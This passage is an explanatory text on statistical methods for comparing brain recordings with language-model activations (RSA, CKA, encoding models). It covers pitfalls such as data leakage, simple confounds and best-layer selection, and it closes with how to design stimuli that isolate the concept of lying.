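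The procedure starts with one activity pattern per statement, which is a list of voxel values for the brain and a list of activations for the model. Within each system, the researchers calculate how different every pair of patterns is. A common measure is one minus their correlation:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

Two patterns with the same peaks and troughs have a dissimilarity of 0, and exactly opposite ones have 2. Researchers can also use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the patterns. *Representational models* favours this distance, or a version of it that accounts for noise, because it doesn't depend on the brain's resting level of activity and is generally easier to interpret.

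The results go into a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each statement. Each pair appears twice and the diagonal contains only zeros, so researchers keep one of the two triangles, which holds $n(n-1)/2$ values for $n$ statements.

The last step is to correlate the brain's values with the model's. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend using ranks. fMRI may stretch some differences in neural activity and compress others, so it is safer to assume only that a model predicts which pairs are more different than others. Spearman's correlation does this by replacing each value with its rank. When there are no ties, it is

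$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. Nili and colleagues prefer another rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, when some of the models predict ties, because Spearman's can favour a crude model with many ties over the true one.

**A hypothetical example with four statements.** A volunteer and two models process an honest truth (A), an honest mistake (B), a lie (C) and a falsehood meant as a joke (D). Model 1 tracks the intent to deceive, so it should separate the lie from the other statements. Model 2 tracks falsity, so it should separate the honest truth from the others. The invented dissimilarities are below, with their ranks in brackets.

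| Pair | Brain | Model 1 (intent) | Model 2 (falsity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: truth, mistake | 0.2 (1) | 0.3 (2) | 0.8 (5) |
| A and C: truth, lie | 0.8 (5) | 0.9 (6) | 0.9 (6) |
| A and D: truth, joke | 0.3 (2) | 0.2 (1) | 0.7 (4) |
| B and C: mistake, lie | 0.7 (4) | 0.8 (5) | 0.2 (2) |
| B and D: mistake, joke | 0.4 (3) | 0.4 (3) | 0.3 (3) |
| C and D: lie, joke | 0.9 (6) | 0.7 (4) | 0.1 (1) |

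For model 1, the rank differences are −1, −1, 1, −1, 0 and 2. Their squares add up to 8, so

$$\rho_1 = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} = 0.77$$

For model 2, the differences are −4, −1, −2, 2, 0 and 5, and their squares add up to 50:

$$\rho_2 = 1 - \frac{6 \times 50}{6 \times 35} = -0.43$$

The brain's arrangement is much closer to that of the model that tracks intent. If the experiment had included only the honest truth and the lie, it would have produced a single dissimilarity, 0.9 in both models. No analysis of those values could have told the models apart, because the lie differs from the honest truth in both intent and falsity. The honest mistake and the joke make the comparison informative because both are false but neither is meant to deceive.

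Four statements are still too few to trust the 0.77. A standard check is to shuffle the statement labels in one matrix and count how often the correlation is at least as high. Four labels have 24 possible orders, and five of them, including the correct one, give 0.77 or more. The p-value is therefore about 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 stimuli for this test, which would give 190 pairs.

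RSA has its own noise ceiling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that even the true model would score below 1, because people's brains differ and each person's matrix is noisy. Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling as a range. For the upper end, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone's. This slightly overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower end, they leave that person out of the average, which slightly underestimates the ceiling because the average comes from limited data. If the best model scores below this range, a better one should exist. If it reaches the range but the range is far below 1, researchers need better recordings to find any remaining faults in the model.

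### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that is popular for comparing neural networks with one another. The "alignment" in its name has nothing to do with AI alignment. It also starts with a table of all pairs of statements, but the entries measure similarity instead of dissimilarity. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, first measure how far the two tables agree, here written $S$, and then scale the result:

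$$S(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{S(K,L)}{\sqrt{S(K,K)}\,\sqrt{S(L,L)}}$$

$K$ and $L$ are the similarity tables of the two systems, $n$ is the number of statements, and the matrix $H$ centres the tables by subtracting their averages. $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$ multiplies matching entries of the two centred tables and adds up the products, so it is large when the same pairs of statements are similar in both systems. Dividing by the two square roots gives identical tables a score of 1.

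In the usual linear version, the similarity of two statements is the dot product of their patterns, meaning that researchers multiply the patterns entry by entry and add up the products. The formula then becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $X$ holds the model's activations and $Y$ the brain data, with one row per statement and the mean subtracted from every column. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $X$ and $Y$ need the same number of statements but can have different numbers of features (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). This makes the measure suitable for comparing thousands of activations with a few hundred voxels, although the basic formula needs a correction for bias.

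Unlike RSA with ranks, CKA uses the actual sizes of the similarities. A few statements with unusually strong responses can therefore dominate the score.

### What each measure ignores

Every measure of similarity ignores some differences between two systems. In the earlier example of the four statements, a model has one activation for intent to deceive and one for falsity, and a brain region responds only to intent. The intent activation is high only for the lie, and the falsity activation is high for every statement except the honest truth.

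If intent ranges from 0 to 10 and falsity from 0 to 1, linear CKA between the model and the region is almost exactly 1. If the ranges are swapped, CKA falls to 0.12, and Spearman's correlation on straight-line distances falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The model contains the same information in both cases, and an ordinary regression can still predict the region perfectly by giving the smaller activation a larger weight.

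An encoding model tests whether the activations contain information that predicts brain activity, even if that information makes up only a small part of the activations. RSA and CKA scores also depend on how prominent the information is. A weak representation of intent may be enough for building a detector, since a probe could still read it. But the claim that a model organises statements as people do needs support from RSA or CKA, because a high encoding score is not evidence for it.

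Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations of a layer's activations, which preserve all distances, and changes in their overall scale. A broader option is to ignore all invertible linear transformations, which stretch or mix the activations in ways that can be undone, because adjusting the next layer's weights can compensate for them and leave the network's output unchanged. They reject this option because the scale of activations influences how a network learns, and because networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on which differences between inputs are largest. CKA meets their requirement. In their tests, it correctly matched the layers of networks trained from different starting points, where earlier measures had failed.

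A measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations provably gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs, so it can't distinguish between them. Ordinary regression has this problem when it is scored on its training data. With 2,304 activations and only a few hundred sentences, it fits any data perfectly, so encoding studies need held-out data.

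| Measure | What can change without affecting the score | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, ordinary regression | Any invertible linear transformation of the model's activations | Weighted sums of the activations predict the brain activity |
| Decoding, ordinary regression | Any invertible linear transformation of the brain data | Weighted sums of the brain data predict the activations |
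| RSA, straight-line distances and ranks | Rotation or overall scale of either system, and any change to the distances that keeps their order | Both systems agree on which pairs of statements differ more |
| Linear CKA | Rotation or overall scale of either system | Both systems have similar tables of similarities, with large differences counting most |

These properties depend on details of the analysis. Ridge regression is sensitive to scale because a small activation needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages. Researchers can avoid this by first rescaling all activations to the same spread. In RSA, rotations do not change straight-line distances, but they can change the correlation distance. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) therefore states the result for RSA only where rotation does not affect the distance. Copying an activation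 adds no information, but *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicates change both RSA and CKA scores, much as making the original activation larger would.

### RSA in practice: a study of creative thinking

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on a task unrelated to deception, but a study of lying could follow the same steps. The study used existing fMRI scans of 170 people, excluding eight. In the creative task, each person saw the name of an everyday object and tried to think of an original use for it. For "kite", one participant suggested using it as paper to write on. In a control task, people named a typical physical property of the object, and the same participant answered "rectangular".

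The researchers gave nearly identical instructions to 24 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations after it processed the instructions and again after it responded. They chose representational similarity analysis (RSA) because each person saw only about 23 objects per task, too few to fit a useful regression.

For each person, the researchers measured the pattern of activity that each of 23 objects produced in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that previous research had linked to creativity. They then calculated one minus the correlation between the patterns for each of the 253 pairs of objects. They did the same for each layer of each model and computed Spearman's correlation between the person's values and the layer's. They divided the result by that person's noise ceiling, which was the correlation between the person's values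 and the average values of everyone else. The layer's score was the median over all participants, and the model's score was that of its highest-scoring layer.

Larger models tended to have higher similarity scores. When the researchers used activations from the end of the instructions, before the model responded, similarity scores had a correlation of 0.55 with model size and 0.52 with the rated originality of the model's ideas. These correlations were calculated across the 24 models, so they don't measure how similar any one model is to the brain. The typical similarity score in this setting was 0.44 for the creative task.

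The result for size is fairly solid. The correlation stayed at 0.45 or above whichever model the researchers left out, and it was 0.65 when they used ranks. The result for originality was weaker, and its correlation fell to 0.26 with ranks, which is not statistically significant. The size result came from the last token's activations and the originality result from an average over all tokens, and each was weaker with the other method. Both relationships weakened once the models had generated their responses.

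In the control task of naming properties, model size had almost no relationship with the similarity score (0.09). This suggests that the trend with model size is specific to creative thinking. But most scores were about as high as in the creative task. With the last token's activations, the typical score for naming properties was 0.34, and half of the models scored higher on that task than on the creative one. Much of the similarity may therefore come from something the two tasks share, such as the meaning of the objects' names.

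Choosing the best layer also raises the scores. Even if every layer were equally unrelated to the brain, some would score higher by chance, and the researchers would report the highest score. Ismayilzada and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the layer with one group of participants and scoring it on the rest. Scores fell by a median of 0.13, or about a third. The largest Qwen2.5 model's score barely changed, from 0.565 to 0.557, but the smallest Gemma 3 model's dropped from 0.278 to 0.011, so almost all of its apparent similarity had come from the choice of layer. After this correction, scores still correlated with model size, at 0.56.

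## Why a high similarity score can mislead

Ismayilzada and colleagues found that larger models tended to resemble brain activity during creative thinking more closely, and many studies of language report a similar trend. This may be because capable systems arrive at similar representations of the world. If so, a rising similarity score could mean that a model is developing representations closer to people's, perhaps including those of deception or intent.

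A model can get a high similarity score for reasons unrelated to deception, goals or values, such as the slow drift of an fMRI signal or the number of words in a sentence. In some widely used datasets, these factors account for most of the score.

### The convergence hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) call this explanation the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become larger and more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Pictures, texts and sounds are all partial records of the same world. A photograph of a dog and a story about a dog both contain information about dogs, so a network that learns from either could benefit from representing the animal.

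Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why different networks might develop similar representations. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and the tendency strengthens with scale. Each additional task rules out some representations, because the network needs one that works for all its tasks. Training on several kinds of data, such as images with captions, narrows the options in the same way. They tested the idea by checking whether pairs of networks place the same items close together, and found that better language models tended to agree more closely with vision models.

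The brain has to make sense of the same world as AI models, so it might have arrived at a similar representation. Huh and colleagues mention this idea only briefly, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, in their review of recent fMRI studies, use it to predict that similarity scores will be higher for larger and more capable models, and for models trained on more tasks or more kinds of data.

The studies generally supported these predictions. Antonello and colleagues found that each doubling of model size raises scores by roughly the same amount. Models trained on images or video as well as text also tended to score higher. Results for the number of tasks were more mixed. Aw and colleagues reported that instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests, raised scores by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they controlled for model size.

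This supports the hypothesis, although Lopez-Cardona and colleagues judged each study's agreement qualitatively, and the studies used different datasets and measures. Even strong convergence would only show that the overall arrangement of representations is similar. Two systems could represent animals, places and tools in much the same way but differ in what they classify as a lie.

### What follows from a successful prediction

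If a model works the way the brain does, it should predict brain activity. Guest and Martin (2023) accept this, but they argue that researchers often reason in the opposite direction, from good predictions to a shared mechanism. This inference, a fallacy known as affirming the consequent, fails because different mechanisms can perform the same function. A quartz watch predicts the reading of a pendulum clock almost perfectly, although it keeps time with a vibrating crystal instead of a swinging weight.

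A failed prediction is, in principle, more informative than a successful one. If a shared mechanism guarantees good predictions, bad predictions rule out a shared mechanism. For example, a clock with a simple pendulum loses time on a hot day because the pendulum's metal rod lengthens. A watch doesn't slow down in the same way, which shows that the two work differently.

With brains, however, the guarantee also depends on the scanner picking up the relevant activity and the regression being able to find the relationship in the available data. A low score therefore counts against a model only if the noise ceiling shows that there was something to predict. The low score is stronger evidence if another model predicted the same activity.

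Guest and Martin are right that a high score proves nothing by itself, but it can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the same score would be without a shared mechanism:

$$\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{not shared}\mid\text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{not shared})} \times \frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{shared})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{not shared})}$$

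Suppose a high score has a 90% chance of occurring if the model and the brain share a mechanism, and a 30% chance if they don't. Observing the score then triples the odds of a shared mechanism. If the chance without a shared mechanism is 80% instead, the odds rise by only an eighth. Leakage, simple confounds and the other problems in this section matter because they make a high score more likely even when no mechanism is shared.

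Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism of vision research. An image-recognition network that relies on texture may predict activity in a brain region that responds to shape, since texture and shape usually go together in photographs. They want more controlled experiments that test specific hypotheses about which features matter. Guest and Martin advise starting with a mechanism that researchers have reason to believe the brain uses, and building a model that has it. A good prediction would then support a specific claim about how the brain works.

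### Leakage between training and test data

fMRI scans taken close together resemble each other, whatever the volunteer is reading. The blood response lasts for several seconds, and the signal drifts slowly as the scan goes on. This causes trouble if researchers shuffle individual sentences before dividing them into training and test data. The second sentence of a passage may end up in the test set while the first and third are in the training set. A regression can then predict the brain's response to the second sentence from the responses to its neighbours, provided that the model's activations are also similar for neighbouring sentences. They usually are, because the sentences share a topic and the model often receives the earlier ones as context.

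Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) shuffled their data this way in one of the most influential studies in the field. They compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, did best and accounted for all of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted the brain recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

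Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings. They built a comparison model that contains no information about language and represents each sentence only by its position. Neighbouring sentences in a passage get similar numbers, and sentences in different passages get unrelated ones. In a passage of three sentences, for example, the first might get (1, 0.6, 0.1), the second (0.6, 1, 0.6) and the third (0.1, 0.6, 1), with zeros in the columns for every other passage.

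With shuffled data, this model outperformed GPT2-XL on the Pereira dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of volunteers reading short passages. On a smaller fMRI dataset of eight stories, it explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL did. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, first released as a preprint called *Illusions of Alignment*. They found that the language-free model accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the Pereira data, over 50% in electrode recordings and nearly all of it in the stories.

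Contiguous splits fix this by holding out whole passages or stories. The language-free model then scores zero, because it has learned nothing that applies to a new passage. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. In the 2024 analysis, its score on the story data was too low to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against GPT2-XL, because the recordings covered just five people and the same model did predict activity in the other datasets.

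Leakage can also change which part of a model looks most like the brain. In the Pereira data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the model's 48 layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated, between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. A researcher who picked a layer using the shuffled scores would probably have picked one that scored poorly with contiguous splits.

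The correct size of the score is harder to establish. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found that scores fell from about 0.35 to about 0.10 when they split the data by passage instead of by sentence. Some of the fall could come from the shared context the model receives. But when they gave the model each sentence without the preceding ones, the score under sentence splitting was still about 0.26, so they tentatively ruled this out as the main cause. The rest of the fall could reflect either the similarity of neighbouring scans or the greater difficulty of predicting responses to an unfamiliar topic. The higher figure is inflated, but the lower one may understate what the model and the brain have in common.

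The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. In a spot check, he found many studies that used contiguous splits, and Hadidi and colleagues now say that most studies use them. Nastase also pointed out that a true result can fail to show up in these small datasets. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores disappeared in the reanalysis, but Caucheteux and King (2022) had found it with about 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG.

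Holding out a block of scans may not be enough, since the scans on each side of the boundary still resemble each other. Binhuraib and colleagues compared splitting methods on two collections of recorded stories. Scores were highest with shuffled data, lower with contiguous blocks, and lowest when the researchers also trimmed the scans at the boundaries.

### Sentence length, position and word rate

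A language model's activations carry information about many simple properties of a text, including a sentence's length and its position in the passage. Brain activity can vary with these properties too, because longer sentences contain more to process and fMRI responses often change over the course of a passage or story. An encoding model can therefore use length and position to predict brain activity, even for whole passages left out of its training data.

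Feghhi and colleagues measured how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could explain. They fitted one regression with the simple features alone and another that also included GPT2-XL's activations. The overlap is

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + model}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variation in held-out brain activity that a regression explains. For example, suppose a model explains 4% of the variation alone, the simple features explain 3%, and the two together explain 3.5%. The model adds only half a percentage point, so the simple features account for 87.5% of what it explained.

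They began with sentence length and position, then added more complex features one at a time. The Pereira data consist of two experiments:

| Features in the comparison | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus word meanings, regardless of context | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in its context | 86% | 93% |
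| Plus grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

Length, position and a list of word meanings were therefore enough to produce most of the score. GPT2-XL explained only about 3% to 4% of the raw variation, so very little was left for anything more sophisticated to explain.

Several studies had found that a language model with random weights predicts brain activity surprisingly well, and some researchers took this as evidence that the design of these models is brain-like. Using the same method, Feghhi and colleagues found that length and position accounted for 98% of the untrained model's explained variance in one experiment and all of it in the other, which weakens the case for that conclusion.

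GPT2-XL can still encode sentence length and position when its weights are random. Its first layer tends to turn random inputs into outputs with a positive average, so summing the activations across tokens gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The model also adds a distinct list of numbers to each token according to its position, so sentences in the same position have similar activations even if these lists are random.

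However, a simple feature can track a real part of language processing. In the electrode recordings, the position of each word in its sentence accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Activity in these recordings probably rises through a sentence because the reader is building up its meaning. A model can predict that rise from word position without representing what the sentence means.

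Nastase also objects that the datasets were unusual because they were small and two of the three used isolated sentences or short passages, which may limit how much context improves a language model's predictions. The researchers also analysed only parts of the brain that respond strongly to any real sentence, while other studies have found good predictions well outside those areas. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple features and language models may be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person. Nastase says many fMRI studies have included word rate and similar controls since 2016.

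The reanalysis also provides evidence that context matters. With contiguous splits, lists of word meanings alone still scored lower than language models on all three datasets. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between models and brain activity are specific to models trained on human language. That would be surprising if any system that tracked length and position could produce these correlations.

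The word-meaning result is probably the most worrying one for safety-relevant concepts. A model could predict the brain's response to a story about fraud because it represents words such as "money", "forged" and "police", without representing one character as deceiving another. Experiments on lying have further confounds, such as the effort of lying.

### Activations with many dimensions

The more varied a model's activations are, the more patterns a regression can build from them. Testing on held-out data prevents the regression from scoring well by memorising the recordings, but a larger set of features is still more likely to contain one that varies with a brain region's activity.

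The raw number of activations is a poor guide to this variety, because many of them may rise and fall together. One common measure is effective dimensionality:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$th of a set of perpendicular directions. If there are only two directions and their variances are equal, $D$ is 2. If their variances are 9 and 1, $D$ is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

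Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found that vision models with higher effective dimensionality better predict the brain's responses to images. The extra dimensions could reflect richer features that the brain also uses, or they could merely give the regression more ways to fit the brain data, and a brain score doesn't show which is the case.

Larger language models may benefit in the same way. Lin and colleagues, whose work Lopez-Cardona and colleagues review, compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and number of activations, and counted only what the trained model predicted beyond the untrained one. The advantage of larger models shrank, and in some comparisons reversed. This seriously challenges the use of scaling trends as evidence for convergence.

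Flexibility can't explain everything, though. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) gave each word a random list of numbers and transformed these lists into up to 2,048 features. It measured variety with intrinsic dimension, which also works when activations lie along a curved surface. A coiled wire extends through three dimensions, for example, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to specify any point on it. As the intrinsic dimension of the random features increased, their correlation with fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of language and speech models had lower intrinsic dimensions and reached correlations above 0.1.

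Researchers can also reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the regression. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, kept the 100 directions along which each model's activations varied most. Parra found that the correlations between language models and fMRI activity survived dimensionality reduction. Reducing dimensions is a useful control when measuring general similarity, but it could hide a specific concept. If a model represents intent to deceive only weakly, that information may lie outside the 100 directions.

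### Different measures, different rankings

Encoding models can rank the same two AI models in the opposite order from measures such as CKA. The earlier example had an honest truth, an honest mistake, a lie and a joke, and a brain region that responds only to the lie. Model 1 is the version of that example's model in which the activation for falsity has ten times the range of the activation for intent to deceive. Model 2 has one activation, which is 1 for the lie, 0.5 for the joke and 0 for the other two.

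| | Correlation of the best weighted sum with the region | Linear CKA with the region |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Model 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Model 1 contains exactly the information the brain region carries, but it separates statements mainly by whether they are false. Model 2 does not fully separate jokes from lies, but its overall arrangement of statements is closer to the brain's.

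The way researchers extract activations can also affect how models rank. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-style models, which see only the preceding words, predict the brain better than models such as BERT, which see the words on both sides. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence. Those activations are a natural summary in a GPT-style model, where only the last token has access to the whole sentence, but the last token has no such special role in BERT, where every token has that access. When Hadidi and colleagues compared 44 models using contiguous splits and the best extraction method for each model, the GPT-style models no longer did consistently better on any of the three datasets.

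Parra used new measures of similarity and confirmed earlier correlations between models and brains, which makes it less likely that the similarity comes from one formula. But two measures can both score every model as similar to the brain and still rank the models differently, so researchers who rank models also need to check that the ranking holds across measures.

### Picking the best result

Most studies report the score of a model's best layer, which is partly due to chance. If every layer had the same true score and independent random errors, the best score among 12 layers would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average, and the best among 48 about 2.2. With a standard deviation of 0.02, that adds roughly 0.03 to a 12-layer model's score and 0.045 to a 48-layer model's. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it could still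 favour models with more layers.

Choosing a model's best layer using the same data that is used to score it inflates the score. In the study of creative thinking, choosing the layer on one group of participants and scoring it on another lowered scores by about a third. Feghhi and colleagues chose the best layer of GPT2-XL using the test data. This made their conclusion harder to reach, because sentence length and position had to match an inflated score. The same choice would be a bigger problem in a study that claims a model resembles the brain.

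Researchers can choose the time delay as well as the layer. For electrode recordings, Cheng and colleagues fitted a separate regression at each of 128 delays between a word and the brain's response, then reported the best result. They did this for every layer, so the selection probably affects comparisons between layers less than it affects the absolute scores.

Averaging can have a similar effect. On held-out data, $R^2$ can be negative, which means the regression predicts worse than guessing the average. Feghhi and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging across voxels, to limit the influence of noisy ones. If one voxel scores 0.02 and another −0.02, their average is zero, but this adjustment raises it to 0.01. Nastase objected to the same step in the later preprint and asked how many voxels it affected.

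### Explanations for high scores

Two studies from 2026 offer possible explanations for the similarity that remains after controls like these. In the first, Cheng and colleagues compared next-word prediction and abstraction as explanations for why a model's middle layers usually predict the brain best. If the similarity comes from next-word prediction, the layers that predict the next word best should also have the highest brain scores. If it comes from abstraction, the layers that represent meaning and sentence structure most richly should have the highest scores.

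The study used six language models, three speech models, and fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. In the language models, next-word prediction improved all the way to the last layer, while fMRI scores peaked 40% to 70% of the way through. Intrinsic dimension also tended to peak in the middle, and across the language models' layers it correlated at 0.88 with fMRI scores. Next-word prediction error correlated at −0.63, which is weaker but in the direction the prediction account implies. In a statistical model that included both measures and also covered the speech models, prediction error contributed almost nothing to the fMRI result.

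Intrinsic dimension alone doesn't show whether a layer represents meaning, so Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on each layer. Probes for meaning did best near the peak in intrinsic dimension, while probes for surface features didn't show this pattern. In one Pythia model, intrinsic dimension and fMRI scores rose together during training, and both eventually peaked at layer 13. The researchers conclude that brain scores are high where a model has built up abstract features of the text, before it narrows them down to a choice of next word. Since training on next-word prediction produced those features, prediction may still contribute indirectly to the scores.

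This is a good explanation of why the middle layers do best in these models, but it may not hold generally. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested both accounts with people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, and found that neither next-word prediction nor intrinsic dimension reproduced how brain scores changed from layer to layer. Its abstract raises the simpler possibility that the scores mainly reflect stable correspondences between word meanings in models and brains, which would fit the results of Feghhi and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that intrinsic dimension doesn't show which features a layer contains.

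In the second study, Guo and colleagues asked why the same model predicts some people's brain activity better than others'. They used brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, trained on about 90% English text, with Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and design trained on about 55% Chinese text. The third model, XLM-R, was trained on many languages. The scores below are fractions of the noise ceiling.

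| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA did best with English listeners and Baichuan with Chinese ones. LLaMA's low score for Chinese listeners mostly reflects its training data, and doesn't mean that their brains process language in a less model-like way. Despite the study's title, grammatical differences between languages were still somewhat related to the scores after the researchers accounted for training data. That part of the result is tentative because the study covered only three languages, each recorded at a different institution.

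Even the layer with the highest similarity score depended partly on language. In XLM-R, scores peaked at layer 15 for English and layer 18 for Chinese. XLM-R splits a Chinese word into 2.4 tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for an English word, so it may need more layers to combine the tokens into a word. Guo and colleagues estimate that this difference in token counts explains up to about 60% of the three-layer difference.

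The two explanations are compatible because one concerns differences between layers and the other differences between training datasets. Both suggest that brain scores depend on the content a model has learned, which is more encouraging than an explanation based on leakage or sentence length. Neither identifies a concept such as deception in that content. *Back to the Feature* argues that a single score does not show what produces the similarity, and proposes examining which dimensions of a model's activations contribute to it. Other researchers have trained models to predict brain activity badly to find out which abilities get worse, as in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026).

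### Controls to look for

A credible study of brain-model similarity should report:

- how the researchers separated training from test data, ideally by holding out whole stories and resetting the model's context between the two sets;
- how well sentence length, position, word rate, word meanings and head movement predict the recordings, and how much the model adds to them;
- the score of an untrained model with the same design, and whether the result survives when every model has the same number of dimensions;
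- which data the researchers used to choose the layer, the delay and the method of combining tokens, since these should not be the test data;
- whether another type of similarity measure gives the same ranking of models;
- raw scores alongside the noise ceiling, including how many voxels had negative scores;
- a significance test that preserves the order of the scans, for example by shifting the whole recording relative to the text;
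- which languages the model learned from and which language the participants heard or read.

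## Testing for one concept rather than general similarity

A study could pass all these controls without showing anything about deception, since most of the score may come from the meanings of individual words. To test for a concept of lying, researchers have to define it and find it separately in people and in the model before comparing the two.

### A definition that settles hard cases

Suppose researchers define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to convince someone that it is true. This definition excludes an actor's lines and sincere mistakes. It includes a hiker who tells a rival that a bridge is closed while believing it is open, even if the bridge did close that morning and her statement is true. A seller who misleads a buyer with carefully chosen facts deceives without lying, so safety researchers may prefer a broader definition that covers him.

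Researchers should decide which cases count as lying before collecting data. Otherwise they could adjust the definition to fit whichever cases their classifier happens to separate. A definition can also rule out a convenient experiment. If lying requires trying to convince someone, a volunteer isn't lying when he gives false answers to an experimenter who told him to do so.

### Stimuli that separate lying from falsity

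The next requirement is a set of stimuli in which lying varies and everything else stays fixed. For example, Anna tells Ben, "The last train leaves at six." Four versions of the story differ in when the train really leaves and in what Anna believes:

| | The train leaves at six | The train leaves at seven |
|---|---|---|
| Anna believes it leaves at six | Honest and true | Honest mistake |
| Anna believes it leaves at seven | Lie that happens to be true | Lie that is false |

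Researchers subtract the average response to the top row from the average response to the bottom row. Each row contains one true statement and one false one, so the effect of truth value cancels out. If a brain region's activity is 1 for false statements and 0 for true ones, both rows average 0.5 and the difference is zero. The four statements in the earlier RSA example didn't allow this subtraction because the only lie was also false.

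Anna says the same sentence in all four versions, but repeated words are still a confound. When she is honest, she both believes and says "six", and brains and models both respond to repetition. Researchers could describe her belief in other terms, such as "an hour after her shift ends at five". They could also add stories in which Anna's words contradict her belief without being a lie, as when Ben asks her to read an old timetable aloud. Readers may also disapprove of liars, so some of the lies should be kind and some of the honest remarks cruel. Researchers can use reading times and comprehension questions to check whether the stories about lies are harder to follow.

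These stories would test how people understand someone else's lie. An experiment on people's own lies needs different controls. If volunteers earn money by lying in a game, for instance, another version of the game should let them make the same selfish choice without deceiving anyone.

### Reverse inference

If a brain region is more active when volunteers lie, activity there can be evidence that a person is lying, but it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how selectively the region responds to lying. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, uses the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental process from brain activity. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a related scanning method, gives the example of the amygdala. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do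 learning, surprise and attention, so its activity doesn't show that someone is afraid.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is a lie when the region is active:

$$P(\text{lie}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{lie})\,P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{lie})\,P(\text{lie}) + P(\text{active}\mid\text{honest})\,P(\text{honest})}$$

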